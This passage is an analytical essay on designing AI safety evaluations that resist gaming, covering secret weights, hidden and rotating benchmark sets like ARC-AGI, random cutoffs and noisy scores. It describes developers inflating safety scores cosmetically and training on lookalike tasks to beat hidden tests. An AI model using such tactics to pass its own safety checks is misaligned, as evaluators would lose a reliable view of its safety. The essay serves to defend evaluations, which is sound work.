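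Hikri and Rosenfeld also used American census data on employment, with simulated responses, and announced a range for each weight. Accuracy rose as the permitted ranges widened, then levelled off, and their method did not use the additional width. They compared it with a rule trained for full disclosure and made vague only afterwards. That rule's accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing on a sample split evenly between the two groups. This is probably the price of opacity again, and it suggests that adding secrecy to a finished test can make the test much less accurate.

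### Hiding the cutoff, the weights or the components

Suppose a composite safety score averages two components, honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests. Each cosmetic point costs the developer 1 on honesty and 2 on refusals. Passing requires an average of 80 and is worth 10. If a model's true score is 76 on both components, its developer can get it to pass by adding 8 cosmetic points to honesty and none to refusals, at a cost of 8 and a profit of 2.

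If the evaluator hides only the cutoff, the developer may game less, but any gaming it does still goes into honesty.

Suppose instead that the cutoff is public and the weights are secret. Honesty counts for either a quarter or three quarters of the score, with equal probability. For the developer of the model at 76, the cheapest way to be sure of passing is now to add 4 points to both components, which costs 12, more than the 10 that passing is worth. It could add 5.3 points to honesty alone and pass if honesty has the larger weight, but that costs more than an even chance of winning 10 is worth. So it doesn't game. A developer whose model scores 78 on both components still does, because it can be sure of passing by adding 2 points to each, for 6. Secret weights have reduced the range of scores from which gaming is worthwhile, and the developers who still game now split their effort across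 both components.

Spreading effort across measures helps only if the effort is real. The worker in Ederer and colleagues' paper neglects one job in favor of another, and both jobs have value. But a developer that fakes honesty and refusals equally is no safer than one that fakes honesty alone. Secret weights also make the result arbitrary for models with uneven scores. A model that really scores 90 on honesty and 70 on refusals gets 85 under one set of weights and 75 under the other.

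A simpler way to get balance is to publish a minimum for each component. If a model needs 80 on both, the developer of the model at 76 again faces a cost of 12 and gives up. xAI's 2025 framework had this form, with separate limits for restricted questions and for lying. Minimums are stricter than an average because the model at 90 and 70 always fails, but an evaluator may want that for safety. They are also the kind of easily understood published rule that Ederer and colleagues leave out of their argument. Where an evaluator can test every component, I see little reason to hide the weights.

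Testing everything may be impossible, however. An evaluator might list fifty hazards and have the budget to test for five. If it names the five, developers can ignore the other forty-five, and it can't enforce a minimum on something it never measures. If it publishes the list and keeps its choice of five secret, every hazard keeps a one-in-ten chance of counting. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to this case and find that testing fewer tasks works like lowering k: workers balance their effort more but bear more risk. They also note that opacity becomes more attractive when the evaluator can afford to measure only one thing. Hiding the components has a better claim than hiding the weights, provided that the full list is public. A developer can't fix a hazard that nobody has told it to look for. (Keeping the questions secret within a named component is a separate defense.)

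### Are large developers cautious enough?

Ederer and colleagues' result fails if the worker is indifferent to risk, and a company that submits many models has reason to be. Suppose each submission has an even chance of winning 10 or nothing. With one submission, the standard deviation of the payoff equals its average. With ten independent submissions, it is about a third of the average. A large laboratory could therefore put all its effort into the easiest component each time and rely on wins and losses averaging out, while a small laboratory with a single model could not.

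That calculation holds only if the weights are redrawn for every submission. If the same secret weights apply to all ten models, the developer wins or loses on all of them together, and submitting more doesn't reduce the risk. Keeping the same secret weights therefore keeps a large developer cautious, but the developer learns more about them from each result.

High stakes also help, since the gap in effort depends on risk aversion multiplied by the pay rate. A company that accepts small gambles may still insure itself when a flagship release depends on the result, and the managers responsible for the release may be more cautious than the shareholders. But a company that will run out of money without a release has a reason to gamble, because failing would leave it no worse off than not trying.

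Hiding the weights also requires less risk aversion under a pass/fail decision than under Ederer and colleagues' pay formulas. In the composite example, a developer that cares only about its average payoff still adds points to both components when its model is at 78. Adding points only to honesty would waste money if honesty turned out to have the larger weight, because points above the cutoff are worth nothing. This reasoning fails further below the cutoff. The developer of a model at 76.5 on both components can't profitably guarantee a pass, so it adds points to honesty alone and accepts a 50% chance of passing. Risk aversion matters most for models like this one, where a cautious developer would hold back and a large one with many submissions would take the risk.

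## The case for hidden and rotating test sets

An evaluator can publish the cutoff and still keep the questions secret. It writes a set of questions that the developer never sees, called a held-out test set, runs the submitted model on them, and reports only the score. If it also replaces the questions over time, the set is rotating. The developer knows what the test measures and that the model needs to score 80, but it can't train the model on the test questions.

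Hidden and random cutoffs make each extra point worth less, while hidden questions raise the cost of cosmetic points without changing what a point is worth. In the earlier example, passing is worth 10, a cosmetic point costs 2 and a point of real improvement costs 3. With public questions, the developer of a model at 78 passes by adding two cosmetic points at a cost of 4. Suppose hiding the questions raises the cost of a cosmetic point to 10, because the developer has to guess what the evaluator will ask. The developer now does better to spend 6 on real safety work, which still earns the full 10. Unlike a wide band, hidden questions can therefore discourage gaming without discouraging real improvement.

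In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and making its design (what it is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does) public. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works this way. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The paper also notes that secrecy is harder to keep in AI, because a student remembers only part of an exam, while a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question in full and could store it.

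Another reason to keep safety tests secret is that their questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may themselves contain harmful information (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025).

### What current benchmarks hide

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a model can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle. It publishes some tasks for anyone to practice on and keeps two sets hidden, one semi-private and one private. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the servers of companies that have agreed not to retain them. It uses the private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, to decide its competitions. In ARC-AGI-2, each hidden set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

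ARC Prize accepts that the semi-private tasks may leak slowly, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The first version lasted from 2019 until 2025. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, enough to raise concern that they could fit their systems to tasks they had never seen.

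Public and hidden scores sometimes differ greatly. The first five rows below come from *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* by ARC Prize, an early comparison on ARC-AGI-1. The last comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system tuned on the public tasks.

| System | Benchmark | Public score | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
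| Ryan Greenblatt's method | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber (2020 competition winner) | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 8% | 4.5% |
| Modality-driven search | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% |

These gaps can have causes other than gaming. ARC Prize says that the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the semi-private ones, so a system should lose some points even without gaming. It considers the two sets in ARC-AGI-2 closely matched, but with 120 tasks in each, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points more often than not. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found drops of 10–20% from public to private scores, but only 13 of the 66 papers it surveyed on these benchmarks reported both.

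ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes. If semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap would also close if models could solve nearly everything in both sets.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems written by experts, keeps its test problems, the models' answers and the evaluation runs private. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) observes that outside researchers can't reproduce results on such a benchmark. It contrasts FrontierMath with the FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which publishes half its test set so that anyone can check part of the result and look for models that do suspiciously well on the public half.

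*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes how LiveBench relies on replacement, updating its tasks every month from recent information sources. A model can't have memorized a question about something that happened after its training ended, so a new question gives some protection even if it becomes public soon after the test.

### Rewarding work on hazards the evaluator doesn't know about

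Hidden questions stop a developer from memorizing a test, but the developer can still prepare for the kinds of task on the test and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, studies this second problem. In its model, a developer that prepares for a task gets better at it, so higher scores reflect real improvement, and the harm comes from the tasks the developer neglects.

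The argument for hiding which hazards a test covers relied on the assumption that the evaluator could publish a complete list of hazards. Truong and colleagues make the stronger claim that a secret test can encourage work on hazards that the developer knows about but the evaluator doesn't.

In their game, a task is anything that gives a model a score, from one question to a whole benchmark. Each of the N tasks has a weight for how much it matters to society. The evaluator wants the model with the best weighted average across all of them, but it knows only some of the tasks. The developer also knows only some, possibly including tasks that the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the reward. The developer then chooses a model. The evaluator then makes any random draws and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

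If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer submits whichever model does best on that set. Truong and colleagues prove that this can always go wrong if the evaluator doesn't know every task. Any model that isn't the best on the published set could do so well on one task outside it that it would be the best model for society overall. The developer would still submit the winner on the published set, because the extra task doesn't affect the developer's payoff. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common. If skills carry over from tested tasks to untested ones, a published set may do little harm.

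Their solution is the single-sample mechanism. The evaluator keeps its collection of tasks secret, draws one at random after the developer has chosen a model, and uses the score on that task as the reward. The developer's best response is to maximize its average score across tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to be drawn.

Suppose a laboratory knows that its model is much less careful in some rarely tested languages. The laboratory has no reason to fix this for a published test in English, but it does for a secret test that it thinks might include those languages, even if the evaluator has never thought of including them.

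The developer doesn't have to dislike risk for this to work, unlike the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model. Like the developer, society cares only about an average here, so the developer makes the right choice if it weights the tasks as society does.

### What the developer has to believe

The mechanism depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues call this difference the total variation distance. To calculate it, take the gap between the two weights on each task, add up the gaps and halve the result. It is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if they have no task in common. The evaluator's shortfall, meaning how much worse the submitted model is for society than the best possible one, obeys

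**shortfall ≤ 4B × distance**

where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task.

Suppose three hazards matter equally, and the developer thinks the test will cover them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance is about 0.13, and the shortfall can't exceed 0.53B. If the developer is sure the third hazard won't come up and thinks the other two are equally likely, the distance is 1/3 and the limit is 1.33B. This second limit is no help to the evaluator, because the shortfall is an average of score differences that are each at most B, so it can't exceed B anyway.

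The evaluator therefore does best when the developer knows a lot about the hazards and believes that the evaluator knows just as much. A developer that correctly thinks the evaluator is ignorant has no reason to look further than the evaluator does. As in Cohen and colleagues' example of a partly disclosed cutoff, the best result depends on the developer being mistaken about the evaluator.

The theorem also assumes that the developer's reward is the score itself, so that every point on every likely task counts. When release depends on a public cutoff, the developer is rewarded only for passing. Suppose the evaluator will draw one of ten hazards at random and release the model if it scores at least 80 on that hazard. A developer whose model scores 80 on nine of them already has a 90% chance of passing. If passing is worth 10, fixing the tenth hazard is worth only 1, and the developer will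 leave it alone if the work costs more than that. Points above 80 are worth nothing on any hazard. Averaging many tasks before applying the cutoff makes it even easier to neglect a few, because strong results elsewhere can make up for them.

### What each round gives away

A score based on one task is very noisy. Suppose a model's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. A score from one random task will typically differ from the model's true average by about 20 points. With 16 random tasks, the typical error falls to about 5 points. Even then, a model with a true average of 78 would reach a cutoff of 80 about a third of the time.

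If σ is the standard deviation across tasks and the evaluator grades k of them, the variance of the average is about σ²/k. The variance is a little lower if k is a large share of the evaluator's collection, and zero if the evaluator uses the whole collection every time.

But using more tasks also reveals more about the evaluator's collection. Truong and colleagues model a series of rounds, as on a weekly leaderboard, in which the evaluator draws k tasks, publishes the results and lets the developer see which tasks it used. If the evaluator's collection is skewed toward some kinds of task, the developer gradually learns the skew and builds its next model to suit. They prove that after t rounds

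**shortfall ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)**

The formula comes from how the developer updates its beliefs. The proof assumes that the developer's initial expectations match society's weights and that it holds them as firmly as if it had already seen N tasks. After seeing kt real tasks, the developer gives them a weight of kt/(kt + N) and its initial expectations the remaining weight. Its new expectations are therefore at most kt/(kt + N) away from society's weights, so the earlier bound gives the result.

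If 10 of 400 possible tasks are drawn each round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after 10 rounds. These make up a fifth of its belief, and the shortfall is at most 0.8B. Since the shortfall can't exceed B, the bound is uninformative once kt passes N/3, which happens in the fourteenth round. A more careful version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2. This lowers the bound after 10 rounds to 0.4B and keeps it informative until round 40, when the developer has seen as many examples as there are possible tasks.

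The result depends more on how firmly the developer is assumed to hold its initial expectations. If they carry the weight of only 20 observations instead of 400, the same 100 tasks make up five sixths of its belief, and it adapts to the real test much sooner. A laboratory with little experience of an evaluator may well hold its expectations that weakly.

### Why new questions aren't enough

In this model, the evaluator draws new tasks every round, so the developer gains by learning what sort of tasks the evaluator tends to use rather than by memorizing old ones. If every edition of a safety test contains new questions but all of them are in English, a developer learns to ignore other languages, just as it would if the questions never changed. Replacing questions protects against memorization, but not against specialization if the new questions come from the same distribution as the old.

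The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened to its own benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without seeing any hidden tasks. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the generated puzzles cover so much of the space of possible puzzles that a hidden one is rarely unfamiliar.

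The evidence that this occurred is suggestive. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the ARC benchmarks' number-to-color code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The model had clearly learned a lot about ARC puzzles, but it could have learned the code from the public tasks, and we can't tell from this episode how many points the training added to its score on the hidden test set.

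According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), leading evaluation platforms are now also used to train models, so training tasks may closely resemble test tasks even if the test tasks stay secret.

ARC-AGI-3's designers concluded that hidden tasks must differ in kind from the public ones. The new version consists of small games without instructions, and each game must be unlike existing video games and the others in the set. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

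Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator correct its test distribution over time. In each round, the evaluator finds a neglected area, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and shifts a share ρ of its test toward tasks in and around that area. If ρ is 0.1, a little under half of the original bias remains after 7 rounds, and about a tenth after 22. The developer keeps learning what the evaluator tests, but this does less and less harm because the test covers more of what matters. Once the test matches what society wants, a developer that specializes in the test also serves society.

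The bound on the shortfall stays above zero because each correction is imprecise. In the paper's numerical check, this imprecision alone adds about 0.4 to the bound, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The simulated shortfall stays under the bound, but the theorem guarantees much less than a full recovery.

Evaluators also have to discover what they are missing. Truong and colleagues suggest incident reports, audits of coverage, comparisons of how rankings change between subsets of the test, and better tools for writing tasks. Their detailed model relies on complaints, and assumes that users run into every kind of task equally often and complain more about worse failures. This is much less plausible for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon than for one that writes poor Portuguese, because the person building the weapon has no reason to complain and the first report may come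 after the harm is done. For the most dangerous failures, the evaluator would have to depend on audits.

### How many tasks to use

An evaluator that corrects its test can afford to reveal more, because what the developer has learned goes out of date. If the developer sees k new tasks per round and a share ρ of its knowledge expires each round, it never has more than about k/ρ useful observations. Putting that number into the leakage formula, without the factor 4B, gives k/(ρN + k). Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to get a total loss per round:

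**L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρN + k)**

Raising k reduces the noise in the first term and increases the leakage in the second. The loss is lowest where one more task would remove exactly as much noise as it adds leakage, which gives

**best k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)**

as long as ρN is greater than σ². If it isn't, the evaluator corrects its test so slowly that the developer will learn its habits whatever it does, and it should use as many tasks as it can to get a precise score.

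Truong and colleagues use N = 400 and σ² = 2 in their check. With these values and ρ = 0.1, ρN is 40 and the formula gives 56.6/(6.32 − 1.41), or about 11.5 tasks per round. With ρ = 0.01, ρN is 4 and the formula gives 5.66/(2 − 1.41), or about 9.7 tasks.

The formula correctly allows more tasks when correction is faster, but its recommended value barely changes when ρ rises tenfold, while the simulated optimum rises from 3 to 34. Truong and colleagues defend the formula as a practical rule because, at ρ = 0.1, the losses are nearly the same over a wide range of k. Even so, an evaluator should use it only as a rough guide.

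Setting σ² to 2 is also a problem. If scores run from 0 to 1, their variance can't exceed 1/4, so using 2 amounts to deciding that noise is particularly harmful. With σ² = 1/4, the formula recommends between 3 and 4 tasks at ρ = 0.1. This treats a unit of variance and a unit of leakage as equally bad, and an evaluator can't determine from the mathematics whether they are.

### The simulation on MMLU-Pro

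To test the theory, Truong and colleagues started with 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which questions draw on the same abilities, and found eight underlying skills. Their simulation used 400 questions as the full set of tasks. The evaluator knew about four of the skills and had 90 questions that needed only those four. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight, so it could improve one skill only by weakening another.

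When the evaluator published its questions, the developer put its capacity into the four visible skills, and publishing more questions didn't help. Under the single-sample mechanism, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best result for society. The benefit shrank when the developer knew about fewer skills or had fewer questions, as the theory predicts.

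Truong and colleagues then ran 200 rounds with different values of k and ρ. Without correction, the shortfall grew steadily, and faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The total shortfall over all rounds ranged from under 0.1 to more than 7, and was largest when the evaluator revealed many questions and corrected slowly. They remark that many benchmarks do this, since they publish everything and seldom update.

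The simulation shows that the theory is consistent and that its effects can be large under its own assumptions. It isn't evidence of how AI companies behave, because only the relationships between questions come from real data. The developer, its beliefs and its responses are all simulated. The developer's fixed capacity also forces it to sacrifice untested skills, whereas a real laboratory with a larger budget could improve on everything. The researchers acknowledge that developers' beliefs can be inconsistent or impossible to measure, and that practical engineering problems may slow specialization.

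*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a wider market in which language models played some of the participants. When benchmarks switched from public to private questions, most scores moved closer to users' satisfaction with the models. On a few benchmarks, the gap widened because the hidden questions shifted credit toward the wrong abilities. Hiding the questions doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong abilities, and it makes the flaw harder for outsiders to notice.

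### What it costs to keep a test fresh

Good questions are expensive to write. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) notes that FrontierMath needed a Fields Medalist and gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult benchmark, recruited more than 1,000 experts across 50 countries. ARC-AGI-3's designers built 135 environments and tested the performance of 458 people, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacement questions become more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that still distinguish between the best models.

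These costs limit how fast an evaluator can correct its test. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a large public benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. HELM was limited by the work of adding them. An evaluator with a similar backlog would have a low ρ, and the theory offers the least protection when ρ is low.

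An evaluator with few questions also has to accept noisy scores or reuse the same questions more often. ARC Prize limits spending to $10,000 per evaluation and reports a single run without averaging. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but if a release depends on the result, some models near the cutoff will pass or fail because of noise. A developer could then gain by asking for repeated tests, and each one would expose the questions again.

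Replacing questions also makes it hard to compare scores over time. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, one system scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The 2025 winner scored 24%, because that competition used ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take people about ten times as long to solve. With a fixed cutoff of 50%, the older system would have passed and the newer one would have failed.

Smaller differences between editions are harder to spot. If a new edition is 3 points harder, a model that would have scored 82 on the old one gets 79 and fails, although the published cutoff is still 80. An evaluator can estimate the difference by carrying some old questions into the new edition, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked. If the evaluator has also corrected the test's distribution of questions, the two editions measure different things by design, and no adjustment can make their scores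 equivalent.

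## The case for drawing the cutoff at random

Hidden cutoffs and hidden questions become less effective as developers learn about them. A random cutoff has nothing to leak, because the evaluator publishes the band and the odds, and a developer that knows both still can't tell where the cutoff for its own model will fall.

Braverman and Garg show that randomizing the cutoff can help an evaluator when candidates can game their scores, because the odds of acceptance then affect which scores the evaluator sees. Randomizing doesn't help when all candidates are honest, because ignoring some of the information in a score can only make decisions worse.

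### How a lottery beats every fixed rule

In their two-group example, where moving from 1 to 2 means giving up half the value of a pass, accepting half of the unqualified 1s along with all the qualified 2s raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. Suppose the evaluator accepts 1s with probability p. An unqualified candidate who moves up gains 1 − p and gives up 0.5, so moving is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 0.5. If p is 0.4, everyone moves to 2 and accuracy drops back to 50%. If p is 0.6, nobody moves, but the evaluator passes more unqualified candidates than it has to, and accuracy is 70%. The best rule gives unqualified candidates the smallest chance of passing that keeps them from gaming, which is 0.5 in this example.

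If moving up costs k instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of (1 + k)/2, so a lottery is less accurate when gaming costs less. Its accuracy is 95% when gaming costs 0.9 but only 55% when it costs 0.1.

Braverman and Garg also have an example in which a lottery separates candidates who can imitate each other for free. Three equal groups score 1, 2 and 3, and only the 1s are unqualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, and reaching 3 costs 0.9 from either. The rule always accepts 3s, never accepts 2s, and accepts 1s 10% of the time. People at 2 move to 3, people at 1 stay where they are, and about 97% of decisions are right. But someone at 2 could also drop to 1 for free and take the 10% chance, which is worth exactly as much as a certain pass at a cost of 0.9. The example works only if people at 2 choose to move to 3, so it is a fragile basis for a safety test.

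### Why the most efficient rule leaves nobody gaming

Under Braverman and Garg's theorem, a rule whose pass probability rises no faster than gaming costs can achieve the best efficiency (accuracy minus what qualified candidates spend on gaming, with a pass worth 1). The proof starts from any rule at all and works out what each candidate nets under it, meaning the chance of passing it would end up with minus the cost of getting there. A new rule then gives each candidate that net amount as its chance of passing without moving. Nobody games the new rule. If moving somewhere else still paid, the candidate could have done better under the old rule by following the same path. (This assumes that going somewhere directly never costs more than going by a roundabout route.)

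Unqualified candidates pass no more often than before, so accuracy on them cannot fall. Qualified candidates may pass less often, but their chance of passing drops by no more than the effort they used to put into reaching the cutoff, and the effort they save makes up for the drop.

When passing is worth 10 and each cosmetic point costs 2, the developer of a model at 82 spends 6 to reach the published line at 85 and nets 4. The new rule instead gives that model a 40% chance of passing with no spending, which is also worth 4. A model at 84 gets an 80% chance and one at 80 gets none, so the rule amounts to a cutoff drawn evenly between 80 and 85. Developers are as well off on average as before and no longer waste a total of 25 on cosmetic points, but of the five models in that range, an average of 2.5 now fail when they should pass. Moving the band down to 77.5–82.5 halves the errors to 1.25.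 Even then, the lottery beats the error-free line at 85 only if wasting the value of one release is at least half as bad as one wrong decision.

### Two good rules and a coin toss

Braverman and Garg's results cover a single score. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider rules of any kind. The best lottery over rules can never do worse than the best fixed rule, because a lottery can put all its weight on one rule. They claim it does strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and a second, equally good rule calls for a different response from candidates. They think this is realistic when features overlap. Two rules might then rely on different features, and gaming both would be harder than gaming one.

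To prove the claim, Geary and Gouk choose between the two rules by tossing a coin. No response by candidates can be the best one against both rules, so at least one rule faces a response that isn't the best against it. Their proof treats a candidate's best response as the one that maximizes the evaluator's error, so they conclude that a rule facing any other response makes fewer mistakes.

That step is wrong in general, because candidates maximize their own payoff. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that gaming harms the evaluator only when the candidate is unqualified. When a qualified candidate passes by gaming, the evaluator makes the right decision, so a lottery that discourages this candidate creates a mistake.

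A counterexample can be adapted from a star-shaped case that Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) use for another purpose in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. Suppose an evaluator can require either certificate A or certificate B. Eight safe developers hold neither, and getting either one would cost each of them 60% of what a release is worth. Of two unsafe developers, one holds A and the other holds B, and exchanging one certificate for the other costs more than a release is worth.

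If the evaluator requires A, the eight safe developers buy it and pass. The unsafe holder of A also passes, which is one mistake in ten. Requiring B works equally well, so both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin between A and B after the developers have chosen what to buy, a half chance of release isn't worth paying 60% of its value. The eight safe developers therefore buy nothing and fail, while one of the two unsafe ones passes, making nine mistakes in ten. Making A more likely can persuade the safe developers to buy it, but they still fail whenever B comes up, so no lottery between these rules does better than requiring A.

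If the eight developers without certificates are unsafe and the two holders are safe, the numbers reverse, and either fixed rule makes nine mistakes while the coin toss makes one. Geary and Gouk's claim seems to also require that the gaming the lottery prevents come mainly from candidates who should fail.

They also argue that an evaluator needs about as many examples to learn a good lottery as to learn a good fixed rule. The proof again assumes that the best response has a property that doesn't follow from its definition, so this result needs checking too.

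### Drawing before or after developers respond

Ahmadi and colleagues study an evaluator that judges a long series of candidates, draws its rule at random for each one, and has to learn the best rule as it goes. If it draws the rule after the candidate has responded, then in the worst case it keeps making at least k/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule would, where k is the number of disguises open to a candidate. If it draws the rule first and shows it to the candidate, the average number of mistakes per candidate beyond those of the best fixed rule shrinks toward zero. Hutton and colleagues speed up this learning to the rate possible when nobody games.

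This seems to contradict the advice to draw the cutoff after submission. But in the certificate example, announcing the draw can help. If developers learn the result of the coin toss in time, the eight safe ones buy the right certificate, and the evaluator again makes only one mistake.

On the safety test, however, a random cutoff doesn't prevent gaming if the evaluator announces it before developers submit. If the evaluator draws a cutoff between 77.5 and 82.5 and announces it, every developer within five points below it games its score up to the cutoff. Among twenty models spread evenly from 70 to 90, an average of five then pass wrongly. When the draw comes after submission, the average is 1.25 errors, counting both wrong passes and wrong failures.

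The two results apply to different situations. Drawing first suits an evaluator that doesn't yet know which rule is best and faces candidates who arrive in the most damaging order, while drawing afterward suits one that knows where the true standard lies and wants to discourage gaming. Some of the methods that Ahmadi and colleagues designed also learn by occasionally passing everyone, which removes any reason to game, but a safety evaluator could hardly do that.

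### Will the evaluator keep its word?

If a random cutoff succeeds in preventing gaming, the evaluator will be tempted to ignore it. When nobody games, every score is genuine, and the evaluator can see that the model at 82 is safe and the one at 78 isn't. It could then classify every model correctly by using a fixed cutoff of 80 instead of the drawn one. In the example with two groups, this would raise accuracy from 75% to 100%.

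But developers who expect the evaluator to do this will game the cutoff. Breaking the promise once avoids 1.25 errors among the twenty models. If developers then treat 80 as the real cutoff, five unsafe models pass in every later batch.

Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a lottery is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the evaluator can become even more accurate by abandoning it after candidates have responded. An evaluator that cares only about accuracy will willingly decide at random on candidates who show a given score only if they are as likely to be qualified as not. It could then reject all of them without losing accuracy, which would turn the lottery into a fixed rule that does at least as well. A lottery that the evaluator would follow without being bound to it is therefore no more accurate than the best fixed rule.

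They add that the problem grows when there are many evaluators, as in college admissions. One college has little effect on how much applicants game overall, so it has little reason to accept worse decisions for everyone's benefit.

Separating the test from the decision can reduce the temptation. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a designer who commits to a test and a decision-maker who is free to use the result however it likes. They show that this arrangement works as well as one that also binds the decision-maker. The test contains the lottery and reports only a recommendation. In the two-group example, it would recommend every qualified candidate and half of the unqualified ones. Two thirds of the recommended candidates would be qualified, so a decision-maker who couldn't see the scores would do best to follow the recommendation. A testing institute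 could send a regulator the result of the draw and withhold the score.

### Noisy scores instead of a random cutoff

Braverman and Garg's own answer is to make the score noisy and keep the rule fixed. In their version of the two-group example, qualified candidates always show a 2, and unqualified candidates show a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. The evaluator accepts everyone who shows a 2. An unqualified candidate could give up 0.5 in utility to guarantee a 2, but that would raise its chance of passing by only 0.5, so it doesn't. Accuracy is again 75%, and the evaluator has no better rule to revert to, because it can't see which candidates are really 1s.

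They also work out how much noise is enough when it follows a bell curve. The chance of passing rises fastest at the cutoff, by about 0.4/σ per point, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Gaming stops paying if that increase is worth no more than the cost of a point, which gives

**σ ≥ 0.4 × V/c**

With stakes of 10 and a gaming cost of 2, σ has to be at least 2 points. An ordinary test may already be that noisy. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, its score on 400 random questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 points. An evaluator that draws 400 new questions for each submission and publishes a cutoff of 80 is in effect already using a random cutoff. This is slightly less accurate than an even draw, with about 1.6 errors among the twenty models instead of 1.25, because bell-shaped noise has to be spread more widely to lower its peak.

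Oddly, the formula implies that the evaluator should learn less about a model when its release is worth more. If passing is worth 60, for example, the noise has to be 12 points, so the evaluator should ask only eleven or so questions.

Noise does not completely remove the temptation either. Once nobody games, the evaluator could get better results by asking more questions. Braverman and Garg suggest restricting the information given to the decision-maker, which is probably easier to enforce than a promise to ignore information the decision-maker already has. For example, a separate body could hold the questions and release only 400 per model.

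Noise can also help when some developers find gaming easier than others do. Braverman and Garg consider two groups that have the same mix of qualified and unqualified members but differ in how hard they find gaming. The best single cutoff suits the larger group, so decisions about the smaller group are less accurate, whether it finds gaming easier or harder (as long as the difference isn't too large). If the noise is large enough to deter even the group that finds gaming easier, nobody games, and decisions are equally accurate for both.

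In one of their cases, noise also improves overall accuracy. The two groups are equal in size, and gaming costs one of them ten times as much as the other. The best fixed cutoff on precise scores achieves about 88% of the improvement over random guessing that would be possible if scores were precise and nobody gamed, and the noisy test achieves about 91%.

### When the band is too narrow

Suppose the evaluator draws the cutoff from 70 to 90 and a cosmetic point still costs 2, but passing is now worth 60. Each point inside the band is worth 60/20 = 3, more than it costs, so a developer that starts gaming continues to 90. Going from 60 to 90 costs exactly 60, the value of passing. Developers whose models score between 60 and 90 therefore raise the scores to 90 and pass whatever the draw, so the random cutoff only moves the bunch from 80 to 90.

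The band is 20 points wide and V/c is 30, so it falls short of the width that stops gaming. It then does exactly what a published line at 90 would do. Unsafe models above 60 pass, whereas under a published line at 80 those above 50 would pass. A published line at 100 would do better than either, because only models above 70 could reach it. (A narrow band can do more if each extra point of gaming costs more than the last.)

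Drawing the cutoff at random from a band of 65 to 95 would stop the gaming, but it would cause 7.5 errors if there were one model at each point of the scale. At stakes of 80, the band would have to run from 60 to 100. At higher stakes, a band centered on 80 would no longer fit within the test's scale.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find the best rule for an evaluator that cares only about approving the right candidates, not about what they spend on gaming. Their main example is a car manufacturer that uses hidden software to lower a vehicle's emissions during tests. If gaming is expensive, the best rule is to raise the cutoff. If it is cheaper, the evaluator raises the cutoff as far as the scale allows and gives candidates below it a chance of passing that shrinks the further below it they are.

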